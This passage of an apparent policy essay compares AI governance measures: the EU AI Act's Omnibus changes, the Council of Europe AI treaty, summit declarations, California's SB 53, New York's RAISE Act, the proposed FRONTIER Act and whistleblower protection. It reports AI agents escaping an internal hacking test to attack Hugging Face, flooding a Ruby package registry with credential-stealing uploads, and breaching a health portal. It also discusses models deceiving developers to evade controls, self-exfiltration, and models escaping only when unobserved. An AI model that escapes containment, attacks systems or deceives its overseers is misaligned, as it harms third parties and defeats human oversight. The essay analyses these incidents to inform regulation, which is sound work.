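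| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | December 2, 2026 |

The right to an explanation remains in the Act but has little practical effect so far. It covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, and the article that classifies systems as high-risk doesn't apply until December 2027. A supermarket that rejects someone today would probably argue that she has no such right yet. She can complain to an authority, but the developer doesn't yet have any duties for high-risk systems to breach.

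Many tools will be exempt for longer, because a system on sale before the new date doesn't have to comply until its developer significantly changes the design. Until then, the developer can keep selling unchanged copies. Systems meant for public authorities are an exception and have to comply by August 2030. The exemption gives companies a reason to launch early and a reason not to redesign a biased tool, since a big enough improvement would bring it under the rules.

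The Omnibus also made smaller cuts. A developer that claims the exemption for narrow tasks still has to register its tool, but no longer has to publish a summary of its reasons. Equality bodies now have to request documents through the market surveillance authority, which must respond without undue delay. Deployers can reuse parts of their data-protection assessments in the rights assessment, which seems sensible. The Act no longer applies directly to machinery, although the Commission has to write equivalent safety rules for it by August 2028.

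Meanwhile, the AI Office has gained power over providers of general-purpose models. Since August 2 it has been able to demand documents from them, evaluate their models, order them to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine them up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the powers took effect days after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. A team of 36 is small for evaluating every frontier model sold in Europe, and the Omnibus promises the office adequate resources without naming a figure.

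The Omnibus also put the AI Office in charge of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI built into very large online platforms. The AI Office can inspect companies' offices, question staff and impose daily penalties. It must answer a national authority's request to act within four months. A company under investigation gets the preliminary findings, access to the file and a review by the CJEU. A person whose complaint starts an investigation gets none of these procedural rights.

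Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, makes the opposite complaint, that the Act still demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real". She is right that most of the duties survive, and they may look much the same as before to a company deciding what to build in 2027.

The rights side lost more in the Omnibus than the safety side. Most of the uses whose rules the EU postponed by 16 months, such as hiring, policing and public benefits, are listed as high-risk mainly because they threaten rights. Product-safety law still covers medical devices and industrial robots during the delay. Discrimination and data-protection law still covers job applicants, but they have to wait for the checks meant to find patterns of discrimination that an individual applicant can't see. The new ban on sexual images is an unusually concrete gain for rights.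 The Omnibus did not change the duties on systemic risk, which are closest to what safety researchers wanted, and they became enforceable on time.

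## The Council of Europe convention and the AI summit declarations

The EU AI Act covers only AI that companies sell or use in Europe. Beyond the Act, governments have produced two main kinds of international text on AI. One is a treaty on AI and human rights, the Framework Convention, which the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature on September 5, 2024. The other is a series of declarations from AI summits, starting with the summit Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023.

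The Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU, has 46 member countries and is best known for the European Court of Human Rights. It started work on the treaty in 2019, and its members' diplomats and lawyers negotiated the text with the EU and eleven other states. British officials organized the Bletchley summit in a few months, with help from a government taskforce whose advisers included Yoshua Bengio and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Unsurprisingly, the treaty is mostly about rights and remedies, and the Bletchley Declaration about dangerous models. But the Council of Europe's (2024) explanatory report on the treaty lists the declaration among the texts that inspired the negotiators.

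### What the treaty requires

A state that joins the treaty must make sure that AI is used consistently with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The treaty applies the state's existing obligations to AI and creates no new human rights. Most of what it adds is procedure.

The articles on remedies would help someone in Mariam's position. If an AI system could significantly affect human rights, the state must make sure that somebody documents how it works, that affected people get enough information to contest its decisions, and that they have an effective way to complain to an authority. These duties cover any decision that the system made or "substantially informed". The GDPR's ban is narrower because it no longer applies once an official genuinely reviews the result. Where appropriate, people must also get enough information to contest the use of the system itself, which could help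 when one bad rule has harmed thousands of people.

But each state decides what counts as a significant effect or a substantially informed decision, and it must provide remedies only to the extent that its other international obligations already require them. A government that wanted to change very little could probably do so without clearly breaking the treaty.

The treaty also wouldn't cover every automated decision. It defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to produce an output, and the explanatory report contrasts this with simpler software that only follows rules written by people. Robodebt applied a fixed rule, dividing annual income by 26, so it would probably fall outside the definition.

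The provisions on risk are closer to what safety researchers ask for. States must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, in proportion to the severity and probability of the harm. Where appropriate, they must require tests before a system's first use and after any significant change. They must also consider whether some uses need a ban or a moratorium. The explanatory report recommends, where appropriate, built-in limits that "cannot be overridden by the system itself". A researcher worried about loss of control would want much the same thing, although the drafters were writing about human oversight of decisions that affect people's rights.

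An AI-assisted pandemic would arguably fall under these duties, because human-rights law requires states to protect life. However, the treaty has no special rules for frontier models, and it exempts most research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face suggests that this exception could matter a great deal.

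### Private companies and national security

The duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, a state can either apply the treaty's principles and obligations directly or take "other appropriate measures", which may be voluntary. The United States reportedly pressed for this flexibility during the negotiations.

Norway chose to apply the obligations directly, and Ukraine chose other measures. The EU promised to apply them through the AI Act, although most of that law's duties for high-risk systems don't start until December 2027. The Council's parliamentary assembly, PACE, warmly welcomed the final draft, even though it had asked for a treaty addressed to everyone involved, with mechanisms to ensure that states carried it out.

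The treaty does not cover national defence. States also don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, though those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. The treaty covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake.

The human-rights advocates writing in Just Security complain that recent instruments, including this convention, either lack effective enforcement or exempt the uses that cause the worst harms. They have surveillance and military targeting in mind, but safety researchers should also be concerned about the exemption. Governments are likely to treat AI that can break into computers or help make weapons as a matter of national security, so the treaty may not apply to the systems that could kill the most people.

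### How a HUDERIA assessment works

The treaty requires states to have risks assessed but doesn't set a method. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) provides one for assessing an AI system's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It is based on a proposal by the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. HUDERIA has four parts, which Jordan's Takaful programme can illustrate, although Jordan hasn't joined the treaty.

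An assessment usually starts with a context-based risk analysis. The National Aid Fund would write down what the formula is for, who it affects and what could go wrong in its design and use. It might notice that counting only Jordanian citizens understates the size of some women's households. It would also ask whether an algorithm was a suitable way to choose recipients, a question that Kaminski thinks risk regulation usually omits. A low-risk system needs little further work.

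The fund would next consult the people affected. Applicants could have told it that they needed an old car to fetch water, or that badly insulated flats use a lot of electricity. The fund would then assess each possible harm in more detail and write a plan to reduce it, including remedies for people the formula had wrongly rejected. It would repeat the process as the system or its surroundings changed.

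Under HUDERIA, assessors rate a harm by its probability and severity. Severity depends on how serious the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether it is reversible. Suppose one fault delays 10,000 payments by a week, costing each family $20, and another permanently ends home care worth $3,000 to each of 50 disabled people. The delays cost more in total ($200,000 against $150,000), but a HUDERIA team would almost certainly address the lost care first. An economist could reach the same answer by valuing the care at more than its price. HUDERIA makes the reason for this priority clearer, but it gives less guidance on weighing a small chance of a huge harm against a certain but smaller one.

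It also works best when a system has a definite purpose. A team can list the people a welfare formula affects, but a frontier model could affect almost anyone.

HUDERIA isn't binding, even on states that join the treaty. In June 2025, the Council launched an academy and an online platform to help people use the methodology, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of Europe launched HUDERIA Methodology for risk and impact assessment*. There is little public evidence yet that an assessment has stopped or changed a system.

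### One ratification so far

Twenty states and the EU had signed the treaty by late October 2026, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). Only the EU had ratified it, at a meeting in Moldova on May 15, 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The United States signed on the day it opened for signature, under President Biden.

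The treaty takes effect a little over three months after the fifth ratification, and at least three of the five must come from Council of Europe members. The EU isn't a member, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. Because of the waiting period, the treaty could not have been in force in early December 2026 even if four more states had ratified the day after that count.

Once the treaty is in force, its members will meet as a Conference of the Parties. Each must report on what it has done to implement the treaty within two years of joining and periodically after that. The conference can make nonbinding recommendations on how to interpret the text. Members must settle disputes over the treaty through negotiation or other peaceful means. The treaty gives individuals no international body to complain to, though each state must have an independent domestic body to oversee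 compliance. A state can leave with about three months' notice.

### The summits turn from catastrophe to access

At Bletchley, governments warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, intentional or not. They were especially worried about hacking, biotechnology and disinformation, and mentioned bias, privacy and human rights more briefly. They undertook only to study the risks together, develop policies at home and meet again.

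The governments that met in Seoul the following May were more specific about severe risks. Ministers cited models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons, and models that could evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves. They planned to propose thresholds for such risks before the next summit. The leaders' declaration also set innovation and inclusion as goals alongside safety, the first sign of a change in emphasis.

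The statement from the Paris summit in February 2025 left out the thresholds. It was mainly about wider access to AI, competition, jobs and energy use, and it dealt with safety largely by praising the earlier summits. Vice President JD Vance told the meeting that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. The United States refused to sign the statement. Britain also refused, partly because it thought the text did too little about national security.

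The New Delhi declaration of February 2026 went further in the same direction. Its main themes were access to AI, skills, economic growth and the use of AI in science, and it presented security largely as a way to build trust. Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, told the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. The United States then signed the declaration, a strong sign that it required little.

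| Summit | Signatories | United States | China | Some results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed | An international scientific report on AI safety |
| Seoul, 2024 (ministers' statement) | 27 countries and the EU | Signed | Did not sign | Safety commitments by companies, and plans for a network of safety institutes |
| Paris, 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations | Refused | Signed | Current AI, a public-interest partnership that started with $400 million |
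| New Delhi, 2026 | About 90 countries and organisations | Signed | Signed | Voluntary schemes to share AI tools and resources |

The companies' promises changed in a similar way. In Seoul, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu, agreed to publish safety frameworks and set thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. In New Delhi, companies promised to share anonymised statistics on how people use AI and to test models in more languages. These are worthwhile commitments, but they would not prevent a company from releasing a dangerous model.

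### Harris's question

Kamala Harris, then the US vice president, challenged the first summit's priorities in a speech in London on the day it opened. She described a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfake photographs, and asked, "is that not existential for her?" She asked the same about an elderly man who loses his health coverage because of a faulty algorithm. In *Contesting AI Safety*, Wang (2024) interprets her question as "safety for whom?" and argues that talk of a risk to all humanity hides the harm AI already does to people in ordinary use.

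Harris's question is a good reply to anyone who thinks only extinction risk warrants a summit. It is weaker as an argument about definitions, because "existential risk" refers to threats to humanity as a whole, and a rule against deepfakes does nothing to prevent a pandemic. Harris wanted governments to address a wider range of harms, including catastrophic ones. In the same speech she warned about AI-made biological weapons and announced an American AI safety institute.

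Wang calls safety a "boundary object", an idea loose enough for groups with different aims to work on it together. This describes the summits well and explains how their subject could change so much in just over two years. When catastrophe became less prominent, access and growth took its place, but the woman in Harris's example got no new way to complain or sue. The EU's ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent does more for her than any of the four declarations.

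### Provisions side by side

| | Framework Convention | Summit declarations | Seoul company commitments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Binding force | Binds states that ratify, once it takes effect | None | Voluntary |
| Who is protected | People whose rights AI affects, and democratic institutions | Humanity in general, and later countries with little access to AI | The public |
| Which harms count | Violations of human rights and damage to democracy or the rule of law | Catastrophe at first, then mainly exclusion from AI's benefits | Severe risks, with thresholds that each company sets |
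| What happens on breach | Negotiation between states, and non-binding advice from the conference | Nothing | No set penalty |
| United States | Signed but has not ratified | Signed all but the Paris statement | Most leading American developers signed |
| China | Not a signatory | Signed all but the Seoul texts | Zhipu signed |

China's absence does much less damage to the treaty's aims than it would to an agreement on catastrophe. Whatever China does, Norway can give a Norwegian applicant reasons for a decision and a way to appeal it, but it can't protect her from a pandemic that starts with a model trained in a country outside the agreement. Lawyers therefore have good reason to prefer a detailed text with fewer members. Safety researchers have good reason to want both superpowers to take part even if the resulting text is vague, though the vague texts don't restrain either one.

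### What each has changed

The treaty has changed little so far. The EU, the only party that has ratified it, is relying on a law it had already passed. The clearest effect is in Switzerland, where the government decided in February 2025 to ratify the treaty and set out to draft the necessary changes to Swiss law by the end of 2026.

The treaty's defenders can point to Convention 108, an earlier Council of Europe treaty on data protection. It opened for signature in 1981, took more than four years to get five ratifications, and had no court of its own. But Britain passed its first data-protection law in 1984 largely so that it could join. The European Court of Human Rights has also drawn on Convention 108 when interpreting the right to privacy, and it could use the AI treaty in the same way, which would give people an indirect route to a binding judgment against their government. This defence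 has merit, but the process is slow and will help least with frontier models, which are changing much faster than personal databases did in the 1980s.

The summits produced visible results sooner. Britain created its AI Safety Institute around the time of the Bletchley summit, and in late 2024 the institute and its American counterpart published joint tests of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Some of this would have happened anyway, since the British institute grew out of the taskforce that had helped prepare the summit. Both governments later removed "safety" from their institutes' names.

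The *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned at Bletchley, has outlasted the summits' focus on AI safety. Bengio chairs it, about 100 experts contribute, and some 30 countries, including China, nominated advisers for the first full edition in January 2025. That edition covered bias and privacy as well as weapons and loss of control. The report makes no policy recommendations, which helps governments that disagree about policy accept the same evidence. Even so, the United States did not back the second edition in February 2026.

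The Seoul commitments probably had the most effect on companies. Anthropic and OpenAI already had safety frameworks, but Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published theirs during the Paris summit or in the two weeks before it. The summit was the deadline for publishing, which probably prompted them. By March 2025, 20 companies had signed the commitments, but METR counted only 12 that had published a framework. In 2026, when Anthropic replaced its promise to pause, nobody was responsible for deciding whether the new policy was consistent with its Seoul commitments.

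The Seoul commitments are voluntary, but they could still have legal consequences for the companies that signed them. After an accident, a claimant in a negligence case could cite them as evidence of what a careful developer does, and cite the safety report as evidence that the danger was foreseeable. In the United States, a regulator could also treat a broken public promise as a deceptive trade practice, as regulators have done with companies' privacy policies.

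## Published safety plans and incident reports

California turned part of the Seoul commitments into law. SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers of frontier models to publish a safety plan, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. New York and Illinois have since passed laws on the same subjects, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The EU imposes similar duties on developers of general-purpose models, and members of Congress have proposed a federal version called the FRONTIER Act.

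Disclosure is useful to both approaches. A claimant can cite a published plan, like the Seoul commitments, as evidence of what a careful developer does, and regulators and journalists can compare the plan with what the company did. Risk analysts mainly want data on near misses. If one in every 100 escapes from a test environment caused serious damage (an invented figure), an analyst who heard about every escape would have 100 times as many cases to learn from as one who heard only about the damaging ones.

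In 1995 Cass Sunstein called this kind of consensus an incompletely theorised agreement. People accept the same rule for different reasons and leave their deeper disagreement unresolved. For example, one person may want to protect a rare plant for its own sake, and another because it might yield a medicine. Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas suggested in 2021 that people worried about AI's present harms and people worried about its long-term risks could cooperate on policy in this way.

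SB 53 seems to reflect both approaches. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature finds that transparency can advance accountability and that incident reports help the government monitor emerging dangers. But these two sets of reasons can conflict when legislators decide what counts as an incident and who may read the reports.

### Duties under the four laws

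SB 53 requires a large developer's plan, which the law calls a frontier AI framework, to cover ten subjects, including how the developer tests for dangerous capabilities, protects unreleased models from theft, uses outside assessors, and manages the risks of using its models internally. The developer decides what to promise on each subject, but the state can fine it for breaking those promises. The developer can also change its promises. For example, SB 53 would let it drop a promise to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026, as long as it published the revised plan and its reasons within 30 days.

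The developer must also publish a report when it releases a new model, with summaries of its risk assessments and their results. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it sends the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It may redact trade secrets and security details from what it publishes, but it must describe what it removed and why.

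New York's RAISE Act copies most of this. The amended text from the New York State Senate also requires a large developer to file an ownership statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs before it can develop or operate a frontier model in the state. This resembles a licence, except that nobody checks whether the model is safe.

The FRONTIER Act (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), or H.R. 9925, would add yearly outside audits and let a federal official set minimum requirements for the plans. The largest companies would also need a licensed assessor to judge whether their precautions are good enough. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Calculating expected loss is more central to this bill than to any of the other laws, but the bill doesn't include a method for estimating the probabilities.

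The table compares the main duties. For the EU, it includes the voluntary Code of Practice.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU rules | FRONTIER Act (proposed) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; the plan is only for those with revenue above $500 million | Same as SB 53 | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Developers above 10^26 operations; the plan is only for those with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
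| What they publish | A safety plan and a report on each new model | The same, with a more detailed plan | Under the code, summaries of plans and model reports where needed to reduce risk | A safety plan, model reports and a redacted yearly audit |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
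| Who receives the report | California's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office | A new Under Secretary of Commerce, and state attorneys general who opt in |
| What the public learns about incidents | Yearly anonymised totals, from 2027 | Yearly anonymised totals, from 2028 | No duty to publish reports | Yearly anonymised totals sent to Congress, from 2028 |
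| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation per day |

The penalties differ more than the duties do. A developer with $20 billion in revenue that reported an incident 30 days late could owe $1 million in California. The FRONTIER Act would allow a fine of up to $30 million, and the EU's limit would be $600 million. A company that expected to lose a large contract by reporting an incident might well prefer to pay California's fine.

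### Deaths, rights or loss of control

SB 53 and the RAISE Act use the same definition of a critical safety incident. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. The definition also includes harm from a catastrophic risk, which has a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage.

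The remaining category doesn't require any injury. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), which recommends amendments to SB 53 alongside its *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, objects that a developer can't confidently judge whether deception shows such an increase in risk.

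A law meant to prevent catastrophes therefore mostly applies only after somebody is hurt, as tort law does. It isn't especially useful to victims either. On LawAI's reading, a developer might not have to report an AI agent that destroyed $900 million of property without injuring anyone.

The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold for harm to people. A "serious incident" includes one death, serious harm to someone's health, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It also includes serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU law meant to protect fundamental rights. Including these breaches reflects the accountability-centred approach, because unlawful treatment counts even if nobody is physically hurt.

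The FRONTIER Act's definition is closer to what safety researchers want. It keeps SB 53's categories but counts theft and loss of control even when no one is killed or injured. The next table applies the definitions to some possible events.

| Event | SB 53 and RAISE Act | EU rules | FRONTIER Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spies copy a model's weights, and nobody is hurt | No report | Report, on the Commission's reading | Report |
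| An agent escapes from a test and hacks another company, without physical damage | Probably no report | Disputed | Probably a report |
| A chatbot contributes to one user's suicide | Probably no report | Report, if the model led to the death | Probably no report |
| A model leads an employer to discriminate unlawfully | No report | Possibly a report | No report |
| An agent acting alone does $2 billion of damage | Report | Probably a report | Report |

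The government would probably learn of more warning signs of catastrophe under the FRONTIER Act than under SB 53, but the act would do no more than SB 53 to help a family like Adam Raine's.

### The Hugging Face attack as a legal test

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal hacking test and broke into part of Hugging Face's computer systems. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents involved took part in the attack. LawAI's analysis explains why the AI Act might not cover this incident, although safety researchers would expect any reporting law to do so.

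The problem is the Act's definition of a serious incident, which was written for AI systems with a particular use and wasn't adapted when the EU added rules for general-purpose models. Hugging Face isn't critical infrastructure under EU law, and there is no public evidence of a sufficiently serious breach of fundamental rights. That leaves serious harm to property. In this part of the Act, "property" seems to mean physical objects, and the attack didn't damage any.

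The European Commission has tried to fill the gap. Its guidelines treat serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents and give the "(self-)exfiltration" of a model as an example. LawAI argues that "self" implies the model can be the attacker as well as the target. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, also requires reports of serious cybersecurity breaches that a model directly or indirectly led to, but neither the Code nor the guidelines bind courts.

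LawAI thinks the broader reading fits the law's purpose, which is to keep the AI Office informed about systemic risks. That is a convincing argument about what the law ought to cover, but a weaker basis for a fine, because a company could fairly object that hacking does not appear in the definition it had to follow. A lawyer who cares about due process should want the EU to rewrite the definition before punishing anyone under the broader reading.

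The Act may also not apply to some of the models. It mainly covers models on the EU market, and the main model behind the attack was one that OpenAI did not intend to release. But agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol were also involved, and OpenAI released that model on July 9, while the incident was under way. LawAI thinks the Act probably covered the incident because of Sol's involvement, and that a proper report then had to describe the unreleased model too. If only unreleased models had been involved, OpenAI would have had a stronger argument for not reporting the incident.

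In the end OpenAI told both the public and the AI Office. It did not report an earlier incident in May, when its agents flooded a registry of packages for the Ruby programming language with hundreds of uploads, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. It has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. If a company reports one attack and not another, regulators are partly relying on its goodwill.

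SB 53 didn't cover the attack on Hugging Face, and Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called that a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). It is also unclear whether the main model was trained with enough computing power to count as a frontier model. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). An executive order has since required state officials to recommend a definition that covers such incidents.

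LawAI wants developers to report model escapes, autonomous cyberattacks and stolen weights even if no one is harmed. The duty would cover all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, including those still in training, and would also require them to report near misses that the developer considers important. LawAI also wants companies to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that they can't avoid reporting incidents by not looking for them.

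The FRONTIER Act reached the House on July 23, days after news of the attack. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute, interprets the Act's "loss of control" category as covering any escape from a test environment, but calls for the bill to define the term. The commentary also warns that fewer reported escapes could mean either that models have stopped trying to escape or that they have learned to try only when nobody is watching. Incident counts are therefore weak evidence of safety unless someone also checks how well the developer can detect incidents.

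### Who may read the reports

All four laws largely keep individual incident reports from the public. A risk analyst can easily accept this, because companies will probably be more candid if a report doesn't lead straight to a lawsuit. Aviation partly supports this view. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, people who promptly and voluntarily report near misses almost always qualify for immunity from discipline, and there is now about one fatal accident per 100 million commercial flights. Other safety rules also contributed to that record.

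The EU's code is more cautious about immunity. Zhang and colleagues note that under the code, filing a report does not count as an admission of wrongdoing. LawAI suggests that the EU could go further and protect companies from sanctions if they report.

Confidential reports are much less useful to victims and journalists. Suppose an agent wrecks a hospital's computer systems, and its developer had reported two similar escapes the year before. Those reports would be strong evidence that the danger was foreseeable, but the hospital might never learn about them. A statement in a press release from Rep. Trahan's office describes the July escape as the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors", yet the bill would send reports of such incidents through a confidential channel.

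Compromise is possible. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests, but the hospital could still ask a court to order the developer to hand over its own records. LawAI would let the state publish anonymised findings and warn other developers that have the same weakness. A legislature could also bar claimants from using the report itself in court while leaving the underlying facts available to them.

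Sunstein's idea fits the duty to publish safety plans well, because the same document serves both accountability and risk reduction. It fits incident reports less well, because legislators had to choose between candour and public access, and they mostly chose candour, which suits risk analysts. Disclosure also usually costs companies less than liability, which gives them their own reason to accept it. Broad support for a rule is therefore weak evidence that it does much for victims or safety.

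### The first year

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, but the public still doesn't know how many incidents companies have reported, because the first official totals aren't due until 2027. According to the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), New York's reporting duty doesn't start until January 1, 2027. The EU could not enforce its rules until August 2026.

*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the best-known allegation under SB 53. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleges that OpenAI failed to publish risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including for loss of control. The group could make this accusation because it could compare OpenAI's promises with what the company had published. But only California's attorney general can sue, and he has apparently not penalised anyone under the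 law yet.

In late 2025 the French nonprofit SaferAI scored 12 companies' published safety plans against 65 criteria based on risk management in other safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that combined the best practices found in the 12 plans would have scored 52 percent. SaferAI favours numerical limits on risk, which most companies avoid, so another reviewer might have given higher scores. The scores also predate SB 53's first year. Still, the comparison was possible only because the companies had published their plans.

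Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect California's choices in implementing SB 53 to matter elsewhere in the United States and abroad. The law already has some influence, since New York's law and the federal FRONTIER Act repeat long passages of it. The FRONTIER Act had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors when it was introduced (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). By mid-September, however, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

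### Paperwork in place of safety or liability

A company can comply with a disclosure law without becoming safer. The California State Assembly's analysis of an earlier draft of SB 53 notes that that draft set no particular standards for the plans and only required developers to explain "whether and how" they managed catastrophic risks. A company can easily keep its promises if it promises little, and because the state can fine it for breaking its own plan, its lawyers may advise it to promise less.

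Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* makes the usual argument that disclosure builds the evidence lawmakers need for later regulation. This is reasonable for a first law, but someone has to be able to check the evidence. California's incident form requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and a "short and plain" description. SB 53 doesn't authorise the Office of Emergency Services to demand a technical investigation. The summaries on internal use cover only the assessments a company chose to make, so companies that do less assessment have less to disclose.

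The FRONTIER Act would partly fix this with minimum standards and audits, but *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the Act provides no money and no power to demand documents when investigating an incident. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* expects the regulator to be unprepared and underpowered. It also notes that the official in charge could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, which is a serious flaw if better methods let companies train dangerous models with less computing power.

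Beyond requiring paperwork, the bill would let the commerce secretary suspend a model, even one used only inside a company, after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. The developer could get a quick hearing, where the government would have to justify the order, and then go to court. Violations could cost $10 million a day. This power aims to prevent a catastrophic outcome through familiar administrative-law procedures, although the people at risk would have no equivalent right to challenge a refusal to act.

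Critics also worry that disclosure replaces liability. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, describes SB 53 as trading away safety and liability provisions after tech industry lobbying. SB 53 has no equivalent of SB 1047's duty of reasonable care or provision for damages. The Illinois bill that OpenAI backed would go further by making publication one condition for a liability shield.

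Disclosure requirements replaced a stronger proposal in California, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act both state that they don't limit rights or remedies under other laws. Someone injured by a model can therefore still sue for negligence, although neither law gives them a new claim for a missing plan or a late report.

The FRONTIER Act carries a greater danger of this kind. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, it would stop states from imposing new duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports. Its targets are SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. It would preserve generally applicable laws, which should protect most injury claims. But *Congress moves at tech pace* warns that if a court struck down the federal disclosure duties, perhaps because they forced companies to speak, the ban on state duties might survive. A victim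 could then still sue, but with less public evidence than under SB 53. The commentary proposes a one-sentence amendment tying the ban to the federal duties.

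## Whistleblowers and outside assessors

Incident-reporting laws depend on companies to detect and report their own failures. If a company doesn't, the government may still find out from an employee or from an outside assessor the company has given access. The employee risks being fired and the assessor risks losing access, so what they reveal depends partly on how the company can retaliate.

### How whistleblower protection works

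Suppose an engineer learns that her company left a worrying result out of its published report on a new model. Whistleblower law protects her only if it covers that kind of information and she discloses it to a recipient the law lists, such as a regulator or a manager who can investigate. She normally also needs reasonable grounds to believe the information. If she meets these conditions, the company may not dismiss, demote or otherwise punish her for the disclosure.

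A company that dismisses a whistleblower will usually give some other reason, so the burden of proof matters. Under California's SB 53, whose employee provisions FindLaw reproduces, she has to show that her disclosure probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. If she wins, she can get damages and her legal fees. A court can also intervene before the trial, and in deciding whether to do so, it must consider whether other employees would become afraid to speak up.

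Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect reports of illegality, so they may not protect someone who reports a lawful danger. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, imagine an OpenAI employee who warned the government in advance about the escape that led to the Hugging Face attack. It is unclear whether any law would have protected her. Federal law has long protected reports of a "substantial and specific danger", but only for government employees. New York extends similar protection to private-sector employees, but most states don't.

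### The 2024 exit agreements

This gap became well known through a dispute at OpenAI. The company asked departing employees to sign a promise never to criticise it, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher there, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk. OpenAI backed down after the press reported on the agreements.

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, and that whistleblower laws didn't help because many of the risks they feared didn't yet involve breaking any law. They wanted employees to be able to raise concerns anonymously with the company's board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation,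 and to go public if that failed.

Other whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. According to Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, they alleged that OpenAI's agreements required employees to get approval before telling federal authorities anything and to give up any whistleblower reward. OpenAI says it has since corrected the agreements.

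### How one employee's right becomes evidence about risk

A ban on retaliation looks like a typical accountability-centred rule, since it gives an identifiable person a claim against her employer. It also affects how much a regulator learns. Suppose 20 people know that a company has hidden a dangerous test result, and each has a 1 percent chance of reporting it without legal protection and a 5 percent chance with it. (The figures are invented.)

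If the 20 people decide independently, the chance that at least one of them reports the result is about 18 percent without legal protection (1 − 0.99^20), 31 percent if the law protects four of them, and 64 percent if it protects all 20. A company that expects a leak also has less reason to hide the result. The definition of a protected employee therefore matters a good deal even to someone who cares only about total risk.

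More reports will also mean more mistaken ones, and a regulator has to be able to act on the accurate ones. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that California's attorney general, who can receive these reports, has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law.

### Three sets of rules

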